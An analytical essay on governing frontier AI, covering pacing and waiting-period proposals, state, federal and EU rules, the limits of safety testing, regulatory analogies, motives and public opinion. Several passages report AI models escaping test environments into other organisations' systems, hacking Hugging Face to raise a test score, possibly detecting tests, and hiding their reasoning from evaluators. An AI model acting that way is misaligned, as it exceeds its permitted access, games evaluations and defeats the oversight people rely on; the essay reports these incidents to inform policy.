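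California may go furthest. On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations under which the state, instead of the companies, would set safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has already signed two bills to create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

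All these plans need evaluators and reliable tests, and both are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. It found that OpenAI explained how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure risks, set thresholds or train assessors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, warns that disagreements over definitions have often held up legislation. The training thresholds in California and the EU, for example, differ by a factor of ten.

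Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Slowing down or stopping

Most of these measures apply to one model at a time, while pacing would slow the development of successive models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to do this, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

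In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that a federal law include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time partly to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

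Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two, but the waiting period would probably gain much less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If each new model makes research 50 per cent faster than the one before, the work done in a 60-day wait would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the company loses 20 days. Over six generations it would lose about 120.

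*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland still supports the 14-day wait, partly as practice for a longer one.

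Others want to halt development completely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The bill from Sanders and Casar would write a ban into law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. The court has to decide whether a law written for ordinary commerce can stop a whole field of research, and the plaintiffs may find that harder to establish than the danger.

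Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI companies to stop now and finds the 14-day offer almost too small to discuss.

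| Measure | What triggers it | What the developer must show | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, largest models** (in force) | Training above 10²⁵ FLOPs | That it has tested for serious risks and reduced them | European Commission | Mostly the regulator | Sale in the EU |
| **EU, high-risk uses** (postponed) | Use in a listed area, such as hiring | That the system meets set standards | The developer or a certifying body | The developer | Sale and use in the EU |
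| **California's SB 53** (in force) | 10²⁶ FLOPs; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | That it follows its own framework | The developer | The state, if it sues | Nothing directly |
| **June executive order** (voluntary) | A high score on a secret hacking test | Nothing, but it may offer access | The developer | Nobody | Nothing |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | Training or deploying a frontier model | That its controls work | The company's board | Nobody outside the company | Only what the company chooses |
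| **Anthropic's draft bill** | An imminent threat of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Its tests, to an outside evaluator | A federal judge | The government | Release and internal use |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | A dangerous model | Its safety incidents, within 72 hours | The government | Mostly the government | Deployment |
| **California's recommendations** | Training, development or deployment | That it meets state standards | The state | The developer, except in an emergency | Any stage, including self-improvement |
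| **60 to 90-day wait** (proposal) | A much more capable new model | Nothing | An agency sets the length | Nobody | Use of the model to improve later ones |
| **Superintelligence statement** | Work on superintelligence | Scientific agreement and public support | Not specified | The developer | Development itself |

A developer's revenue or computing power is easy to check but is a poor measure of what its model can do. An imminent threat is what a government would want to stop, but it is very hard to prove. The waiting period partly avoids this trade-off, because nobody has to prove anything once a model counts as much more capable. It therefore also applies to models that turn out to be harmless.

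### What a test can show

A test can show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that a model can't is much harder, because a better question, better tools or more time might have brought out the ability. Showing that a model won't do something it can do is even harder.

Suppose evaluators give a model 10,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. They can be 95 per cent confident that it would do something dangerous in fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 dangerous responses a day. The estimate also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both settings, which might not be true if the model can detect that it is being tested.

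In October 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. This reason will become weaker as models become more capable. METR had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it was not sure that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The review also supports the case for giving evaluators better access, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

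Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of deception. This is one of the most useful evaluation methods, but it is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

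Supporters of testing can accept all this, because a test can be worth running without proving that a model is safe. In the earlier example of option value, a delay was worthwhile if the test caught a little over a third of harmful models. Tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But these replies make a stronger case for requiring tests than for requiring a licence. If officials granted a licence whenever a model passed, people might trust the licence more than the evidence justified.

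Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than decide whether each model is safe enough, because safety arguments about advanced models are hard to judge. Officials can measure computing power, and a company can't get around the limit by arguing that its model is safe. However, the limit would slow safe research along with dangerous research unless it allowed exceptions, and someone would have to decide which research qualified.

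### Use inside the company

Some harm begins before a model is released. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The models did this during tests meant to make them safe to release, so a law that requires more testing also needs to set standards for how companies isolate models during testing.

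The larger worry is that companies use new models to build the next ones. The Straits Times cites METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A company could use a model this way for months and never release it. The June executive order wouldn't affect that model, because its 30-day period comes before a company shares a model with outside partners. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no one has to approve that use. It is unclear how far the EU's duties apply to a model that its developer never puts on the market.

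The newer proposals are meant to close this gap. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge suspend internal use. In November, Amodei went further, saying that companies should have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and that the government should be able to block either through a well-defined process. California's proposal would also involve independent testers at every stage.

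A waiting period before a company uses a model internally is harder to enforce than one before release, because a release is public. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a way to check compliance. For each version of a model saved during training that the company wants to use, it would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's weights. The company could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the new version was needed to stop a harmful model. The company could keep training during the wait, since a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

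The auditor still has to know that the company isn't secretly using a version it never registered. Evaluators with employee-level access might notice one, and whistleblower protections would help. The rule would also need to define "much more capable", because otherwise a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and nobody can recall it, so release is the last point when anyone can control it. Users can also remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so evaluators need to test what the model could do without them. The case for control before release is therefore strongest for these models, though few of the American proposals concentrate on them.

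The House shutdown bill would not cover a foreign laboratory or well-funded start-up that published a dangerous model but earned much less than $500 million from AI. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem because it also covers companies that spend over $1 billion on AI research. The EU's law has no revenue test, and its safety duties apply to the largest models even if the developer gives them away. But if the Commission ordered a model off the market, Europeans could still download it from a website outside the EU.

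Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, blocking an American company's model gains only those months, unless the makers of open models wait too. That delay may be long enough to repair important software, but it helps against loss of control only if researchers learn how to make the next model safe before someone else builds it.

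Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow Chinese companies in other ways. He supports three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz, and wants the government to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China on safety. He also welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline through which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other.

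Amodei's plan depends on safety research succeeding within roughly the length of the American lead. Lifland thinks this greatly underestimates the time needed. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. His plan depends on such an agreement, which neither government has offered. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

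## How the case for controlling AI in advance is framed

Governments have never regulated anything quite like a frontier model, so people who want to control AI in advance usually compare it to something governments already control. In June 2026, Amodei compared it to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He proposed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI. He also wrote that the most powerful AI systems might, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble nuclear material that people could make into weapons, in which case they would threaten humanity as a whole and governments might need harsher rules. In September he borrowed another idea from banking.

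### Drugs, aircraft, nuclear material and banks

The comparisons differ in what they require a company to prove and in how much they assume experts already know.

| Comparison | What the company must prove | What experts need to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Drugs** | That the drug works and is safe enough, in trials before sale | How to measure a drug's effects, but not necessarily why it works |
| **Aircraft** | That the design meets detailed standards | Enough physics to predict how a design could fail |
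| **Nuclear material** | That it may hold the material and can account for all of it | How much material makes a weapon |
| **Banking** | That it remains sound, to supervisors who can see its books | How banks usually get into trouble |

Drug regulators assume that a new drug may well not work and may have serious safety problems. AI developers also have to test their models, because they can't fully explain how the models produce answers. But a drug has a dose and an approved use, and it doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial. A drug trial also limits harm mostly to the volunteers, while a test of an AI model may harm people outside the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face to raise their score on a test, and that they broke into at least one other company.

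The comparison with aircraft assumes a more mature science than AI has. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and then bend a real one until it breaks, and the rules require it to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Nobody can calculate a model's behaviour this way, so an AI agency with the FAA's powers would still lack the science that makes those powers useful. The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, an arrangement heavily criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Regulators could still ground every 737 MAX, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

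The FAA is also a limited model for governing AI because aircraft don't help design their successors. By September, Amodei thought AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation. The FAA has never had to limit how quickly manufacturers improve their aircraft, so it offers no guidance on limiting how quickly AI improves.

Controls on nuclear material restrict who may have it. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can check whether any is missing. Nobody knows what the equivalent amount would be for AI, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so counting models would not reveal the theft. Advanced chips are more like nuclear material, since few companies can make them and nobody can copy them over the internet.

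Amodei wants the rules to become stricter as the danger grows, which is sensible if people can tell when AI has become more like plutonium than an aircraft. But if the first clear sign is a disaster, regulators will still be treating AI like an aircraft when it happens. A better analogy wouldn't solve this problem, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

Others use nuclear comparisons to make different points. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't recommend a policy. Axios quotes two OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. Leo Gao compared rapid self-improvement to a runaway chain reaction, which suggests that there should be a way to slow AI development. Alex Zhao, with the Manhattan Project in mind, feared that governments might accept catastrophic risks to avoid falling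 behind. Slowing down in one country wouldn't remove governments' fear of falling behind, and might make it worse.

The banking comparison supports Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. This arrangement suits a technology that changes constantly, because a supervisor can keep watching after an initial approval. But bank supervisors are backed by the government. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that without that backing, the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

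Karpf's objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against the law that Amodei proposed in November, which would require embedded evaluators. But government backing may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. The government could still use money to protect the depositors, but money wouldn't help against an AI system that nobody could control.

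### From a pause to pacing

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The companies kept training their systems. In its October 2025 statement against superintelligence, the institute called for a ban that would last until the statement's conditions were met, rather than for a fixed period. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

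The employees' statement of July 2026 asked for much less. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it called only for the ability to slow down if necessary. This made it easier for people with different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design a mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in. The 1,200 signatures are therefore good evidence that many people in the industry are worried, but much weaker evidence that they agree on what to do.

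Amodei's September essay asked companies to slow down now. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about dangerous AI from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

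This fits the economic argument that waiting is valuable only if people learn something. But Amodei is thinking mainly of research on the models. Governments could also have used six months in 2023 to hire experts or write laws, and the makers of important software could have used the time to fix it. The stronger objection to an early pause is that companies might have kept buying chips and then caught up quickly, in which case a six-month pause would have delayed today's models by less than six months.

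Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks a pause would have been a blunder, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means. He describes three kinds, in which governments limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, require companies to meet safety standards before continuing, or allow only so much progress at a time. A company might satisfy one without satisfying the others. The vagueness helps to explain the idea's popularity, because a company can call almost any speed "paced", whereas anyone can see whether it has stopped training.

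In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged AI companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" their race for capability. Read strictly, this request could require something close to a pause.

Pacing also appeals to some people who want AI to advance quickly. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about how haste causes mistakes that take time to correct. Leicht makes a political case. He argues that techno-optimists should most fear a government that panics and takes control of the industry, which is most likely if AI advances too fast for officials to cope. A modest speed limit could prevent that. This argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction, but it does assume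 that a modest limit would satisfy a frightened public. Such a limit might instead make stricter ones easier to impose.

Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After the November essay, he decided 85 would have been a fairer figure. He calculates that if Anthropic waits 14 days after each new model and needs six more generations to reach the point of no return, humanity gains 84 days. Even this is generous, since Gould and Bostock estimated 37 days.

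The image is useful because it shows that the success of pacing depends on how much warning tests can give. Slowing down protects a driver only if he can then stop within the distance he can see. A car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and nearly 30 from 50 km/h, so slowing to 50 lets him stop in time if he can see 40 metres ahead, but not if he can see only five. However, the image leaves out competition between companies. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, while Amodei thinks the rivals would carry on.

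Noah Smith doubts that the debate should be about self-improving AI. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon start improving itself explosively and whether to slow down to prevent it (Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). If supporters of control rest their whole case on that forecast, anyone who finds it implausible can dismiss their case, even though a model could help someone make a biological weapon without improving itself.

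### Studies of the stories people tell about AI

Many of the people who first warned that AI might end humanity were technology enthusiasts. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces how transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, went from hoping for boundless expansion to fearing existential threats. In the 1990s, Max More and other "extropians" looked forward to that expansion. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, soon began writing about the disasters that could prevent it. This history helps explain why his definition of existential risk includes a permanent halt to progress.

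Mollie Gleiberman argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, similarly promotes both powerful technologies and their control. For example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has also funded much AI safety research. The two can be consistent, since someone who thinks AI is coming anyway may want careful people to build it. But a small network has still influenced both the technology and the warnings about it, which adds to Cremer and Kemp's worry about who decides which risks everyone takes.

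In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three views of AI by closely reading one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represented people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto represented accelerationists, and a statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented scholars more concerned about present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change.

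Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. MIRI wants a global "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to have more power, including the power to refuse it. This fairly describes how manifestos work, but "disaster will follow unless governments act" is a conditional prediction, and it only makes sense if governments can choose. Oldenburg and Papyshev count even DAIR as deterministic, although it explicitly rejects the idea that AI is inevitable, so their definition would probably fit almost any urgent political text.

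Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to focus on observable outcomes and adjust the rules as they learn. That is good advice for harms people can correct, but it doesn't cover irreversible ones. They acknowledge that their study can't explain how the ideas it examines reach policymakers.

Bareis and colleagues studied many more texts. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for papers on AI and existential risk, found 233, and removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81. Many of these papers compared AI to people or assumed that it would become conscious. Many also gave precise-looking probabilities, which the researchers think lend their authors an unearned air of authority. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

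This is a serious criticism of the academic literature, and it supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint about unjustified probabilities. It is less damaging to the case for control in 2026, because the search predates the hacking incidents and the recent reports of AI speeding up its own development. The search also excluded work that was not peer reviewed, although technical AI researchers often publish first, or only, as preprints and company reports.

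The political part of the paper is less reliable. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen lists existential risk among the ideas he opposes. Their example of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is stronger, because she repeated the 2023 warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament.

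American state governments, by contrast, have mostly given more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. *Regulating AI* examined all 18 reports that state AI committees had published, and scored each out of two for how thoroughly it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine areas, and out of two for the risks. For government services, the reports together scored 30 out of 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks. None of them discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, a danger that appeared in 48 per cent of the research documents used for comparison.

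These results make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has taken over policy at every level. But the sample includes reports from California and Illinois, which both later passed laws on frontier models, so a committee's report may not reliably predict what its legislature will do. *Regulating AI* also cites a deeper criticism of control in advance, from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and others. Regulators who try to manage a technology's risks usually assume that people will adopt it, so they may overlook harms that are hard to measure and never ask whether to use it at all. Pacing is open to the same criticism, because its supporters want to change when more powerful AI arrives but assume that it should arrive.

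### Who gains from control

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Karpf accuses Amodei of seeking this, although he thinks Amodei is sincere. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole industry in *Frontier Overhangs*. He thinks the concern for safety is genuine but that a slowdown would also be convenient. Models have improved so quickly that the leading companies have several business problems, which he calls "overhangs", and slower progress would give the companies time to deal with them. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) is more hostile. Goertzel has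 spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, so he isn't a neutral critic either.

The strongest version of the charge is that slowing every company down keeps the leader ahead. But a company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to defend state laws and lawsuits, as Amodei now does, or to exempt most start-ups. It makes more sense to ask who would bear the burden of each rule than whether Amodei is a good person.

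The financial evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but one day's trading can't show why investors bought them. In its prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding it, though a cynic could also read this warning as advertising for a very powerful product.

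Opponents of restraint have at least as much at stake. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Andreessen's firm has an obvious stake, but most Americans with a pension probably own shares in AI companies too.

### The race with China

The most common argument against a slowdown that doesn't depend on AI being safe is that China would take the lead. It has three premises: China will keep going whatever the United States does, a Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of racing, and slowing down would give up the American lead. Amodei accepts much of the first two but rejects the third if the slowdown is modest. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task is to avoid wasting its advantage. Leicht thinks that "but China" will no longer be enough to stop American politicians from acting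 on their own.

Critics object to dividing the world into rival camps. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes using national rivalry to justify an American company building something its own chief executive considers so dangerous. Amodei's later essays propose talks with China, but a government that believes it must win at all costs has little reason to offer much in those talks.

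Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and this framing affects which remedy would work. Suppose each side scores 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone scores 4, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and only a penalty for racing would change that. But if the winner would probably lose control of what it built, racing alone might score only 2, and each side would prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Inspections might then be enough, whereas in the first case a country would want to cheat even if it knew its rival was complying. Which case applies depends on how dangerous each government believes the technology to be, so evidence about the danger could help bring about an agreement as much as diplomacy.

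### Why a motive does not settle the argument

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever makes it. A swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face even if Amodei wants a slowdown because it will make him richer, and people die when useful medicines are delayed even if Andreessen opposes regulation because of his investments. Amodei's September essay relies mainly on the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face incident, which matter to people alive now, yet Thompson rejects the case for caution partly because he associates it with effective altruists who care about people who may never exist.

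Motives matter more when outsiders can't easily check a claim. When a company reports that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, or safe enough to use internally, few people can verify it, so the company's interest in the answer is a good reason to demand independent tests. Motives can also influence which arguments people hear, since companies with money for lobbying will repeat the ones that suit them. The public may then get a distorted picture even if each argument is sound.

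Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues against dismissing people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, because many of them are intelligent and well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. This is a reason to examine their case carefully, but they can still be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive or what governments should do about it.

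### What the public thinks

The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one, however the pollsters worded the question.

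The wording matters more when people use such polls to support a policy. Someone who thinks AI is developing "too fast" may be worried about extinction, losing a job or a nearby data centre, and may or may not want the government to intervene. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure combines both levels of concern, and a person can be concerned about something that "could" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Neither result shows how many people would accept a smaller pension or a longer wait for a cure in return for slower progress.

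The industry's own warnings may have contributed to the worry. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, expects such admissions to alarm people rather than reassure them. Pollsters could test this by having only some respondents read a company's warning before answering questions about AI. They could also give randomly chosen groups the same policy description, labelled a "pause", "pacing" or a "speed limit", to find out how much of the support for pacing comes from the word.
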